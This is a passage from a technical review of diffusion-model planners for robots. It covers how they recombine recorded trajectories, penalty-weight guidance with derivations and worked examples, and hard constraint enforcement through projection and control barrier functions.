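| No action noise | 0.81 |
| Same noise value for every joint | 1.62 |
| Random start and goal positions instead of action noise | 0.54 |

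O'Mahoney and colleagues treat the U-Net as local, but Clark and Shkurti show that it isn't. The amount of data may explain why it still recombined recordings. O'Mahoney and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in parallel to make their recordings, which is more than the U-Net needed in Clark and Shkurti's maze. How the network receives the start and goal seems to matter more than its architecture. With extra inputs, every column receives the start and goal directly, so the network can learn which pairs go together. The transformer with inpainting did better than the U-Net with extra inputs, even though transformers are not local.

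The researchers added random noise to each joint's commands while recording, so the arm wandered around each straight path. They think the noise helps by breaking the correlations between joints, which lets the model switch between paths that come close to each other. The noise also makes the recordings cover more states near the crossing. The error measure covers only the ends of a plan, so a plan can have a small error and still be infeasible in the middle.

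In another test, the arm had to avoid a sphere between its start and goal, although the training paths were almost straight. With a guidance term for the obstacle, Flow Planner avoided spheres up to four times as large as those the baselines could avoid. No single recording contained such a detour, but some may have passed through the same places, so we can't tell whether the planner reached new states or only recombined states from the recordings.

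### Agreement between clean estimates

*Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* tests new pairings on harder tasks. Its plans are sequences of images, which a second network converts into robot actions. The method chains short segments without averaging their predictions at the shared frames.

The paper measures the error that averaging inherits. Take a chain $x_1, x_2, x_3$, with one segment covering the first two states and another the last two. The chain formula from the section on skill models divides the product of the segments' densities by the density of $x_2$. If $x_j^i$ is the noisy version of $x_j$, the true noisy density minus the chain formula's answer is

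$$p(x_2^i)\;\mathrm{Cov}\big[\,p(x_1^i \mid x_2),\;p(x_3^i \mid x_2)\,\big].$$

The covariance is over the clean values of $x_2$ that could have produced $x_2^i$. It is zero without noise, because then only one value is possible, and at full noise, where the neighbours reveal nothing about $x_2$. The problem arises at noise levels in between.

Suppose $x_2$ is either the left or the right doorway, and $x_2^i$ is too noisy to reveal which. Let each noisy neighbour have likelihood 0.9 under one doorway and 0.1 under the other. If both neighbours are more likely under the same doorway, the correct value is $\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.9) + \tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.41$. If they are more likely under different doorways, it is 0.09. The chain formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in both cases. It therefore gives no higher value when the neighbours agree, which helps to explain why averaged segments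 so often take different routes.

At each noise level, the program estimates the clean version of every segment and measures the mismatch between the last frame of one and the first frame of the next. One mismatch loss adjusts all the joints between segments together. A second holds one side of a joint fixed and pulls the other side towards it, working from the start to the goal and back, which converges faster. The program then replaces part of the random noise in the next denoising step with the gradient of both losses, keeping the step at its usual length so that the images stay realistic.

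The training data contain 300 demonstrations for each seen start-goal pair. The table compares success rates, in per cent, for seen and held-out pairs in the benchmark's four scenes. The direct policy is a diffusion model that receives the current image and a goal image and outputs actions.

| Scene | Direct policy, seen / held-out | CompDiffuser, seen / held-out | *Compositional Visual Planning*, seen / held-out |
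|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | 96 / 42 | 60 / 51 | 97 / 96 |
| Drawers | 50 / 18 | 20 / 18 | 53 / 52 |
| Cubes | 60 / 24 | 32 / 34 | 64 / 65 |
| Puzzle | 47 / 12 | 10 / 9 | 50 / 50 |
| Overall | 56 / 15 | 17 / 16 | 59 / 54 |

Averaging the noisy predictions succeeded in at most 1% of attempts in any scene. The new method's overall success rate falls from 59% to 54% on the held-out tasks, but only because more of those tasks belong to the hardest scene. Within each scene, the two rates differ by at most one percentage point.

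On a real arm, the new method succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on start-goal pairs seen in training and 18 of 20 on held-out pairs. We would expect this from a planner that learns only from short clips, because it never learns which start goes with which goal and so gains no advantage from a demonstrated pairing. The direct policy learns whole tasks and loses most of its ability on new pairings.

Agreement between segments helped much less in the maze experiments, where RCD's overlap term alone did not change success rates. This is likely because CompDiffuser's segments already receive their neighbours' states as input, whereas the segments here are otherwise independent. The method is also limited in practice because someone has to choose the number of segments (three to six here) and a plan takes 17 to 62 seconds to generate.

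### Building the coverage into the training data

Another group of researchers thinks the planner shouldn't have to recombine anything. If a planner fails on long routes because its recordings are short, they argue, we should give it longer ones. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, introduce SCoTS, which builds long trajectories from short recordings before the planner is trained:

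1. It learns a map of the states in which the distance between two points approximates the number of steps needed to travel between them. Two places on opposite sides of a wall are then far apart, even if they are physically close.
2. It picks a random recorded segment and a random direction on this map. It then finds recorded segments that begin near the current endpoint, and chooses the one with the best combined score for progress in that direction and distance from places already visited.
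3. A diffusion model redraws the chosen segment so that it starts exactly where the current trajectory ends.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the trajectory is long enough, and a separate network fills in the actions.

Lee and Choi generated 5 million samples for each dataset and trained a hierarchical planner on them. The planner generates sparse waypoints, then fills in the states between them. They tested it on eight OGBench datasets, including two "explore" datasets in which the ant wanders with very noisy actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

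| Dataset | Hierarchical planner, original data | Hierarchical planner, SCoTS data | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant stitch | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Ant, giant stitch | 0 | 87 | 65 |
| Ant, large explore | 13 | 98 | 27 |
| Average of all eight | 25.4 | 96.8 | 77.9 |

The comparison between the first two columns is stronger because the planner is the same and only the data differ. The lead over CompDiffuser may partly come from a different low-level controller. But the gap in the giant ant maze is larger without replanning (84% against 27%), which suggests that the plans themselves are better. Several repairs that leave CompDiffuser's network unchanged also reach more than 80% in that maze, so longer training data are not the only way to reach that level.

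The generated data also helped methods that don't use diffusion. HIQL's average rose from 36.4% to 73.4%, whereas data from SynthER, which generates single transitions, raised it only to 38.3%. The benefit therefore seems to come from long trajectories, not just from more data.

Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion*. Their method, progressive trajectory extension, joins short trajectories into longer ones over several rounds. They note that a planner needs long trajectories to learn long plans, but that long trajectories also make the model worse. Their planner therefore makes coarse plans for the whole route and finer plans for its parts, and one version handles all the time scales with a single network. They report strong gains over earlier planners.

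Whether generated training data count as seen depends on what we are evaluating. The generator uses only the original recordings and does not know the test goals, so the whole system reaches goals that no recording connects to the start. However, the planner itself may have trained on trajectories that run almost exactly from a test start to a test goal. Its success then shows that the generator recombined fragments well, but is weak evidence that the planner can. A fair comparison with CompDiffuser should therefore treat SCoTS and its planner as one system that recombines fragments during training instead of during planning.

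Recombining in advance means the planner does not have to work out every join between segments while denoising, but it may work less well when there are too many combinations to generate. Lee and Choi also note that their map assumes travelling from A to B takes as long as travelling back. That is roughly true in a maze but false for many tasks with objects, because a robot can knock over a glass of water much faster than it can restore it.

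### A test that separates recombination from extrapolation

A test of whether goals are really unseen has to control which trajectory fragments the recordings contain, as well as which pairs of start and goal. One could build a large maze from identical rooms and record the robot in all but a few of them. The rooms have to be identical because otherwise the data would not show where the walls of the unrecorded rooms are, and any planner could only guess.

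The goals would fall into three groups: those with the whole route covered by single recordings, those with the route covered only by several recordings together, and those reachable only through a withheld room. Researchers could then compare each planner with a simple program that only splices recordings, switching from one to another where they nearly touch. That program should reach most of the second group and none of the third. A planner that does no better has shown only that it can recombine recordings. A planner that also reaches the third group has extrapolated, and withholding two or three rooms in a row would show how far it can extrapolate.

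Researchers should check each plan against the maze's walls before the robot moves, because a low-level controller might fail in an unfamiliar room even if the plan is good. They should also withhold the rooms before generating any training data. If generated trajectories still cross a withheld room, researchers should attribute the extrapolation to the generator, not to the planner trained on those trajectories.

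Eq-Net would probably reach the second group of goals but fail on the third, because its shift equivariance applies to time, not space. If it learned to cross a room at one end of the maze, an identical room at the other end would still have unfamiliar coordinates, and nothing in the network's design would let it apply what it had learned.

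## Constraints as added penalties: what the weight does and does not control

A planner that recombines its recordings to reach a new goal may still drive the robot across the wet floor. The simplest way to discourage this is to add a penalty term to the score. With an ideal sampler, a larger penalty weight always makes the plans avoid the wet floor more on average. How much they avoid it at a given weight depends on the reward and the trajectory prior, and real samplers add errors.

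### Why planners use penalties

An engineer can add a penalty after training, using any cost that has a gradient, and can raise its weight when the robot carries something fragile. The robot motion planner in *Motion Planning Diffusion* (2024) sums costs for collisions, joint limits, the task, velocity and acceleration. *DynaGuide* (2025) combines guidance signals to steer a robot policy towards several outcomes at once and away from others, which an ordinary policy with a single goal image cannot do.

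Penalties can also adapt a planner to a new robot. Ghafarian Tamizi, Honari and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Environment and Cross-Embodiment Path Planning Framework via a Conditional Diffusion Model*, trained a planner called GADGET on one robot arm, in 10,000 simulated scenes with spherical obstacles. Its penalty depends on how close each link of the arm comes to each obstacle, so a new arm needs only a new geometric description. Without retraining, GADGET solved 90% to 98% of problems on three other arms. The team credits the penalty but did not test those arms without it.

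### What exact sampling guarantees

Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward of a plan, $C(\tau)$ its cost, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ the weights on them. The target is a product of experts:

$$q(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p(\tau)\,\exp\big(\alpha R(\tau) - \lambda C(\tau)\big).$$

Suppose a sampler could draw plans from $q$ exactly. The average of any quantity $f(\tau)$ over those plans is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[f\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_p[w]}, \qquad w = \exp(\alpha R - \lambda C).$$

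The derivative of $w$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-Cw$, so the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_q[f]}{\partial \lambda} = -\mathbb{E}_q[fC] + \mathbb{E}_q[f]\,\mathbb{E}_q[C] = -\mathrm{Cov}_q(f, C).$$

The same steps for $\alpha$ give $+\mathrm{Cov}_q(f,R)$. Substituting the cost and the reward for $f$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_q[C]}{\partial \lambda} = -\mathrm{Var}_q(C), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_q[R]}{\partial \lambda} = -\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,C), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_q[C]}{\partial \alpha} = \mathrm{Cov}_q(R,C).$$

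Raising $\lambda$ therefore never raises the average cost. The average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost, so the weight has little effect once all the plans cost about the same. Raising $\lambda$ also never raises the chance of exceeding a fixed cost limit. Let $f$ be 1 for plans over the limit and 0 for the others. Since $f$ never decreases as the cost increases, its covariance with the cost cannot be negative.

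Increasing $\lambda$ can raise or lower the average reward. If plans with higher reward tend to be penalized more, the covariance between reward and penalty is positive, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers the average reward. But if wet floors are penalized and also slow the robot down, dry routes have higher reward, so the penalty raises the average. The spacing term that helped GSC pack boxes probably raised the reward for the same reason.

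Raising the reward weight raises the average cost whenever reward and cost have positive covariance, even if the penalty is unchanged. Two penalties can interfere in the same way. As the weight on the first increases, the average of the second cost changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance of the two costs, so it rises when that covariance is negative. For example, a robot that keeps further from a puddle may scrape the wall more often.

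### A worked example

Let $x$ be the place in a corridor where the robot stops, in metres from its usual stopping place, and suppose the floor is wet beyond $x=1$. The prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is $R = x$ and the cost is $C = x^2/2$. The log-density of the target is

$$-\frac{x^2}{2} + \alpha x - \frac{\lambda x^2}{2} + \text{constant},$$

which is a Gaussian with mean $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$ and variance $1/(1+\lambda)$.

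With $\lambda = 3$, the standard deviation is 0.5 metres. At $\alpha = 1$ the mean is 0.25 metres, so the limit is 1.5 standard deviations away and the robot stops on the wet floor 6.7% of the time. The chance rises to 31% at $\alpha = 3$ and to 50% at $\alpha = 4$, where the mean lies exactly on the limit. An engineer who tuned the penalty at $\alpha = 1$ and later raised $\alpha$ to move the robot farther forward would multiply the risk without changing the safety term.

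To bring the risk at $\alpha = 3$ back to 6.7%, $\lambda$ has to be about 6. The average stopping place then falls from 0.75 to 0.43 metres. This calculation isn't possible with a learned prior, so the engineer has to find the weight by trial.

An engineer can partly automate the search for a weight by setting a limit on the average cost and raising $\lambda$ until the plans meet it, since raising $\lambda$ never increases the average cost. The algorithm in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) repeatedly adjusts the weight on cost while a policy trains. Adjusting the weight this way controls the average cost, which some individual plans will exceed.

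### Errors from approximate guidance

Real planners do not sample from $q$ exactly. At noise level $i$, the exact guidance term is

$$\nabla \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\alpha R(\tau^0) - \lambda C(\tau^0)) \,\big|\, \tau^i\big],$$

which averages over every finished plan that could have produced the noisy one. Planners evaluate the cost on a single plan instead. Some use the noisy plan itself, while the planner in *Sum of Costs Diffusion with Dynamic Guidance for Motion Planning* (2026) uses the clean estimate.

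When a noisy plan could still pass the puddle on either side, its clean estimate runs through the water. The estimate therefore has a high cost, even though every finished plan that the noisy plan could become avoids the water. The exact guidance term is zero here, but the approximate one can push the plan sideways.

For the Gaussians in the corridor example, evaluating the reward and cost on the clean estimate makes the guidance too strong by a factor of $1 + \lambda\sigma_i^2$, which is 2.5 when $\lambda = 3$ and $\sigma_i^2 = 0.5$. With a perfect network, fresh noise and many small denoising steps, the resulting stopping places have a mean of $\alpha(1-e^{-\lambda})/\lambda$ and a variance of $(1-e^{-2\lambda})/(2\lambda)$. The table shows the chance of stopping on the wet floor.

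| Reward weight $\alpha$ | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Exact sampling | Guidance on the clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 31% | 45% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5% | 4.1% |

The approximation overstates the influence of both the reward and the penalty, so the planner can be safer or more dangerous than the formula for $q$ predicts.

Penalties can also trap a plan. Suppose two round puddles, each with a radius of 1 metre, have their centres 3 and 4 metres along a line, and the penalty inside each is the distance to its edge. Between the two centres, the penalties push the route in opposite directions with equal force. The total penalty is highest there but constant, so a route through this region gets no push. Exact sampling would still avoid the region, because it depends on each plan's total penalty and not only on the local slope.

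Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, found such traps in flow models. They derive an upper bound on the error of approximate guidance. One part of it grows with

$$G(G-1)\,(1-\cos\phi),$$

where $G$ is the number of terms and $\phi$ measures the average angle between their gradients. At the same angle, going from two terms to six multiplies this part by 15. It is only an upper bound, so the actual error may grow more slowly. They also trained a model on clusters of points in a plane and guided it with two classifiers. When the classifiers asked for compatible labels, 100% of samples satisfied both. When the labels conflicted, 90% did, and 28% of the samples lay away from the training data.

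### Local optima and rules without gradients

*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) addresses two cases in which following a gradient is not enough. The paper tests its planner on a simulated robot arm that had to place blocks where the reward was highest. The reward had a broad peak in a poor location and a narrow, higher peak in the best one. Ordinary guided samplers tended to stack every block in the poor location.

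Their planner generates a varied set of plans by making them repel one another. It then adds noise to a copy of each plan, denoises it with guidance towards the reward, and keeps the plan with the best score. On this task it scored 66.8, against 31.1 for Diffuser and 35.7 for a method that samples many guided plans and keeps the best. The planner still scored 66.6 without the repulsion, so most of the gain came from the second stage.

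In another test, the agent had to pick up gold somewhere in a maze on the way to its goal. Whether a plan passes depends only on how near its closest state is to the gold. For guidance, Jeon and colleagues instead used the sum of the distances from all the states to the gold. This penalty has a good gradient but represents the wrong rule, because it pulls the whole route towards the gold when one short detour would be enough. They used the closest state's distance only to choose among finished plans. Their planner scored 43.7 on average in the single-task mazes, compared with 21.1 for sampling many plans and 6.8 for Diffuser.

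Training on the rule itself avoids the need for a substitute. *Non-differentiable Reward Optimization for Diffusion-based Autonomous Motion Planning* (2025) used reinforcement learning with the collision rate as one of several rewards, and reduced collisions from 6.3% to 1.5%. This was better than guiding the sampler with a gradient, but it loses the main advantage of penalties, which is that they require no further training of the model.

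### Sweeps of the penalty weight

Few papers vary the penalty weight and report both violations and task performance. The clearest example is *Safer Trajectory Planning with CBF-guided Diffusion Model for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, which presents AeroTrajGen, a planner for drone aerobatics. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained it on 2,000 flights and tested each version on 200 trajectories with three to five spherical obstacles. A trajectory succeeded if it hit nothing, stayed within 2 metres of a reference flight, and ended within 1 metre of its target. Some versions had an obstacle encoder, a network that gives the model the obstacles' locations.

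| Obstacle encoder | Penalty | Weight | Collisions | Average error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0 | 99.0% | 0.36 m | 1.0% |
| No | Exponential | 2,000 | 46.5% | 0.57 m | 47.5% |
| No | Exponential | 4,000 | 8.5% | 0.69 m | 67.0% |
| No | Logistic | 4,000 | 0.0% | 0.98 m | 42.0% |
| Yes | None | 0 | 12.0% | 1.64 m | 29.5% |
| Yes | Exponential | 2,000 | 2.0% | 1.69 m | 31.5% |

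The first three rows agree with the theory. As the weight rose, collisions fell but the average error grew, because a drone has to leave the reference flight to avoid an obstacle on it. Success still rose, since it requires a flight without collisions.

The shape of the penalty mattered too. At a weight of 4,000, both penalties push a drone away when it is inside the safety distance, but the logistic one also pushes when the drone is just outside it. The logistic penalty led to no collisions, but its success rate was 25 points lower, and the drones performed the requested manoeuvre 68% of the time, compared with 94% without guidance. Zero collisions in 200 trajectories is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The paper's conclusion gives an average success rate of 92.4%, well above any in this table.

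Jeon and colleagues varied the weight on their guidance towards a reward, which tests the same tension with the prior but doesn't measure violations. With weights of 25, 50, 100 and 200, the planner scored 67.8, 68.2, 67.1 and 64.0 on the task with two peaks, so the score changed little over a fourfold range of weights and then fell slightly. But the default weights were 62.5 in the maze, 100 for the robot arm and 0.1 for a four-legged ant, so a good weight for one task is little help in choosing the weight for another. They also found that the best weight in the maze depended on how far the gold was from the shortest route.

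In its review of earlier work, *CAPE* (2025) also describes *Motion Planning Diffusion* as highly sensitive to one guidance weight, which often needs tuning for each environment. In the driving planner of *G2DP* (2026), a guidance scale of 0.2 was too weak to correct unsafe samples reliably, and performance peaked with a weight of 0.95 on occupied space.

Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues left GADGET's penalty weight fixed and varied the form of the penalty. For each link of the arm and each obstacle, they define a number $h$, the squared distance between them minus the square of a safety margin. The penalty applies when $h$ falls too fast from one denoising step to the next:

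$$J = \Big[\max\big(0,\; (1-\kappa)\,h_i - h_{i-1}\big)\Big]^2 ,$$

where $i$ is the noise level and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast $h$ may fall. Control theorists use the same inequality, with real time in place of noise levels, to guarantee that a machine that starts in a safe state remains in one. GADGET loses that guarantee because it applies the rule to denoising and only penalises violations.

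Success was highest with $\kappa$ between about 0.10 and 0.20. A smaller value restricted the updates too much, and a larger one could make denoising unstable near obstacles. Larger safety margins mostly raised the success rate but also lengthened the paths.

A planner can also change the weights as it runs. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) compares this with fixed weights of 0.6 for collisions and 0.4 for speed. Acceleration fluctuated severely in the version with neither the changing weights nor an attention mechanism that responds to distance, but this result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

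*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a broader comparison on 38 tasks with a cost limit. Its planner was the only one whose average cost across the tasks stayed within the limit. Among methods that met the limit, it earned the highest reward on 21 tasks. Of two older methods, one was often too cautious to earn much reward, and the other frequently exceeded the limit.

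### Switching the penalty on

Most experiments compare a planner with and without a penalty at one chosen weight. *DroneDiffusion* (2026) includes such a test on observations from a real drone, with goal and smoothness terms in the guidance objective. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (Yang, Lee and Han, 2026) adds classifier guidance to Diffuser in a maze with a forbidden circle, and in two tasks where a simulated robot had to walk or hop without rising above a height limit. In the last two rows, a negative margin means the plan broke the limit.

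| Test | Violations, without and with guidance | Task performance, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| *DroneDiffusion* | Collisions 14.7% and 7.8% | Goal error 0.61 and 0.72 m |
| GADGET, spheres | Waypoints in collision 13.9% and 8.2% | Success 79.9% and 95.5% |
| GADGET, shelves | Waypoints in collision 6.5% and 5.9% | Success 74.2% and 80.1% |
| Diffuser, maze | Entered the circle 21% and 21% | Success 52% and 52% |
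| Diffuser, walking | Worst margin −7.41 and −0.30 | Score 0.349 and 0.345 |
| Diffuser, hopping | Worst margin −1.60 and −1.84 | Score 0.444 and 0.437 |

The drone ended further from its goal and its movements became jerkier, even though the guidance included terms for both. GADGET improved on both measures, partly because a problem counts as solved if any of 30 sampled plans reaches the goal without a collision. When Ghafarian Tamizi and colleagues ran it on a real arm, 38 of 50 sampled plans succeeded in simulation, and 30 of those 38 avoided collisions on the robot. They suspect errors in the 3D model of the scene caused the collisions in the other eight. Even a perfectly enforced constraint would have this problem, since it could only keep the arm away from where the model placed the obstacles.

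With Diffuser, the same kind of guidance had no effect in the maze, helped greatly in walking and made hopping slightly worse. Yang, Lee and Han report one setting per task, so a larger weight might have worked better in the maze. These results suggest that an engineer can't infer the effect of a penalty on one task from its effect on another.

A penalty also can't replace a prior that takes account of the scene. In the GADGET experiments, *Motion Planning Diffusion*, which relied on its collision cost alone to handle new scenes, solved 90.0% of problems with spheres but only 26.2% with shelves. GADGET without its penalty, but with the scene as an input to the network, solved 74.2% of the shelf problems. AeroTrajGen had fewer collisions with only the obstacle encoder than with only the exponential penalty at a weight of 2,000.

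### Adding more penalties

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of adding more terms. They trained a model for a simulated arm that stacks one cube on another, and the model always succeeded without added constraints. They then added penalties for two obstacles and, in a second test, a smoothness term as well. The table gives the average number of violations per trajectory and the success rate.

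| Guidance method | Two obstacles | Two obstacles and smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients added | 1.2 violations, 12% success | 1.8 violations, 9% success |
| Conflicting parts of the gradients removed | 1.5 violations, 0% success | 2.2 violations, 0% success |
| Weighted particles | 0.6 violations, 32% success | 1.1 violations, 24% success |
| Conflict-aware guidance | 0.1 violations, 72% success | 0.4 violations, 61% success |

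Every method did worse with the extra term. Adding the gradients together left the arm unsafe and unable to stack the cubes, with trajectories that spun erratically or became tangled. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients made the results worse, so disagreement between gradients was not the whole problem. Yu and colleagues' conflict-aware guidance measures how much the gradients disagree and, where they disagree strongly, relies on a small network trained to predict the final reward from a partly denoised plan. In the maze experiments, this network took about ten minutes to train for a new set of constraints.

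In those mazes, adding obstacles also disrupted the model's learned avoidance of the original walls. With two new obstacles and plain summed gradients, 61% of plans hit those walls and 16% succeeded. Conflict-aware guidance succeeded 79% of the time. When Yu and colleagues used six clustered obstacles, 12% of plans succeeded with summed gradients and 34% with conflict-aware guidance. The two tests had different obstacle layouts, but even conflict-aware guidance did poorly in the crowded scene.

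These low rates contrast with the 98.8% that Luo, Sun and colleagues reported with ten obstacles. But their planner added learned energies and checked several candidate plans, whereas Yu and colleagues added hand-written costs that were not part of the model's training.

Current planners therefore rarely rely on the penalty alone. *SearchDiffusion* (Karaf, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), a planner for robots that look for objects, subtracts three costs from a measure of search progress and gives the cost for known obstacles four times the weight of the other two. It accepts a guidance step if the total improves, so enough progress can outweigh a small increase in the obstacle cost. After sampling, it rejects any plan whose first part crosses a known obstacle.

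### Moving the constraint into route choice

Yang, Lee and Han explain why strong penalties produce plans that a robot can't follow. They picture the plans in the training data as lying close to a curved surface in the space of all possible plans. Let $d$ be a noisy plan's distance from this surface, $f_\perp$ the part of the safety force that points directly away from it, $B$ the largest size the learned score can have, and $K$ a bound on a curvature term. They prove that if

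$$d\,(f_\perp - B) > \tfrac12 K,$$

a sufficiently small denoising step increases the plan's expected squared distance from the surface. In other words, the penalty pushes the plan away from realistic movement harder than the score can pull it back. They call this manifold rupture.

The condition is difficult to check directly, so they compared the size of the whole safety force with that of the score in 100 maze episodes. In states where the safety mechanism was active, the median ratio of force to score was 78.7, and the force exceeded the score at least once in every episode. This makes rupture plausible but doesn't establish it, because the comparison ignores the direction of the force.

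The Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser (G2SD) planner removes unsafe places before the diffusion model generates anything. It groups the states in the recordings into a few dozen or more clusters and links two clusters when a recording goes from one to the other in a fixed number of steps. For a new task, it deletes every cluster whose representative state breaks the constraint and finds the best route through the rest. A diffusion model then generates a short segment between each pair of neighbouring states on the route. The constraint has no weight at this stage, so a larger reward cannot make the planner choose a route through a deleted cluster.

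In the maze with the forbidden circle, G2SD succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes and never entered the circle. It also had the highest scores in walking and hopping, with positive safety margins in both. Part of the improvement comes from following transitions that the recordings support. Success in the maze fell to 80% when the program chose routes by distance alone, but stayed between 95% and 98% when it also used the probability of each transition.

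The segments between clusters can still break the constraint. Yang, Lee and Han bound the probability of this by

$$2M \exp\!\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{s^2 H}\right)$$

for a plan of length $H$ with $M$ segments, where $\delta$ is the smallest safety margin along the route and $s$ measures how much the segments wander. With many segments the exponential dominates and the bound becomes small, but with few segments it can exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. It also treats the segments as independent and their wandering as a simple random process.

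G2SD suits tasks in which similar states allow similar next moves. An arm in a given position can do different things depending on whether it holds a box, and Yang, Lee and Han warn that their clusters could merge such situations. For the fetching robot, the graph would have to distinguish being in the doorway with the box from being there without it, or the planner could choose a dry route that the robot can't follow.

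## Constraints enforced during sampling: what is guaranteed and at what cost

The case for hard enforcement is that a strong enough reward can outweigh any penalty term, so a penalty can't guarantee that a rule is followed. Small risks also add up. If each plan has a 1% chance of crossing the water and the robot makes 100 independent plans on one errand, the chance of at least one crossing is 63%. A single collision can be catastrophic (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026, *DiRecT*). Training only on safe recordings doesn't solve the problem, because random sampling can still produce violations (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024, *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*).

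Hard enforcement replaces the penalty's factor, $\exp(-\lambda C(\tau))$, with one that is 1 for plans in the allowed set $S$ and 0 for all others:

$$q(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\;p(\tau)\,\exp\big(\alpha R(\tau)\big)\;\mathbf{1}[\tau \in S].$$

In the corridor from the previous section, the floor is wet beyond 1 metre. With a reward weight of 3 and no penalty, the robot stops at 3 metres on average and stays dry only 2.3% of the time. The formula keeps only the dry part of that distribution, so the robot always stops before the water, at 0.63 metres on average. Raising the reward weight to 4 moves the average to 0.72 metres, and the robot still never enters the water.

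A planner could sample from $q$ by discarding every wet plan, but here it would discard almost 98% of them. Practical methods instead push plans into the allowed set, which gives a different distribution. For example, moving each wet stop to the nearest dry point would put 97.7% of the stops exactly at the water's edge.

### Projecting every noisy plan

Moving a plan to the nearest allowed one is called projection:

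$$P_S(\tau) = \arg\min_{\tau' \in S}\;\lVert \tau' - \tau \rVert^2 .$$

Christopher and colleagues project throughout denoising. Their sampler takes several Langevin steps at each noise level, as annealed MCMC does, and projects after each one:

$$\tau \leftarrow P_S\big(\tau + \eta\, s(\tau) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi\big).$$

One argument for correcting plans early in sampling is that the remaining denoising steps can adapt to the corrections, whereas correcting only the finished plan can move it far from anything the model would generate.

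The last operation is a projection, so the returned plan satisfies the constraint if the program computes that projection exactly. The proofs cover convex sets, where every point on the straight line between two allowed plans is also an allowed plan. They show that, on average, a denoising step violates the constraint no more when it starts from a projected plan than when it starts from an unprojected one, and that the remaining violation shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller. One theorem also assumes that the score is convex, which is hard to check for a trained network.

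A speed limit defines a convex set of plans, but avoiding a puddle does not, because the average of a route to its left and a route to its right runs through the water. Christopher and colleagues rely on experiments for such nonconvex cases, where a solver may find only a locally nearest plan, or none. The guarantee also covers only the numbers in the plan, so it applies to the robot's movement only if the constraint includes an accurate description of how the robot moves.

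Giaretta and colleagues object that a noisy plan should not be expected to satisfy the constraint. Suppose a planned position is 0.8 metres along the corridor and the limit is 1 metre. At the noise level where $\sigma_i^2 = 0.5$, its noisy copy is beyond the limit 27% of the time. For a plan with 20 such positions, only about 0.2% of noisy copies would satisfy the limit everywhere. Projection therefore alters nearly every noisy plan, including those that would have become safe without it.

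Jung, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints*, show on a toy problem that projection can leave samples far from the training data. The training points form a ring, and a new constraint allows only a small part of it. Projecting at each step made all 64 samples valid, but 31 of them were far from the ring. In one example, early noise moved the sample towards a part of the allowed region with no training data, and projection kept it there, although there were valid points on the ring.

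### Control barrier functions on the denoising steps

The rule that GADGET's penalty borrowed from control theory relies on a barrier function. Let $h(x)$ be a number that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance from the robot to the puddle. It is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has some available action that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \;\ge\; -\kappa\,h(x), \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

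The margin $h$ may shrink no faster than $\kappa h$. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, a robot 2 metres from the puddle may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot at the edge cannot move any closer. A robot that starts safe and always obeys the inequality stays safe. More general versions replace $\kappa h$ with another increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h=0$.

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this inequality to denoising. It treats the change in each planned state from one noise level to the next as a robot's action. After each ordinary denoising step, it solves a small optimisation problem (a quadratic program) to find the change closest to the one the network produced that satisfies the inequality for every state in the plan.

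A plan starts as noise, so many of its states start out unsafe. When $h$ is negative, the inequality forces it to rise. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds for every state at every step, all the states become safe after finitely many steps and remain safe until denoising ends. But the simple rule above doesn't guarantee this. If $h$ starts at −1 and rises only as fast as the rule requires, it equals $-e^{-\kappa t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. *MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026), which extends the method to several robots, adds the requirements that the function make $h$ rise fast enough near the boundary to reach it in finite time and that the denoising steps be small. For example, a square-root rule, $dh/dt \ge \kappa\sqrt{|h|}$ for negative $h$, brings $h$ from −1 to 0 within time $2/\kappa$.

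The theorem covers the planned states at the plan's time steps. It doesn't cover the motion between those steps or what the robot does when it follows the plan. Xiao and colleagues leave that to a separate low-level controller with its own barrier functions.

The method can also trap a plan. Suppose early noise puts the robot on dry ground to the left of the puddle at timestep 50 and to the right of it at timestep 51. Denoising would normally pull the two positions together, but the constraint keeps both from passing through the water, so the finished plan can jump across the puddle in one timestep. Xiao and colleagues propose two variants to reduce trapping. One lets states break the inequality by some amount, called slack, and phases this out as denoising ends. The other starts with a constraint loose enough for the noise to satisfy and gradually tightens it.

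### Constraining only the finished plan

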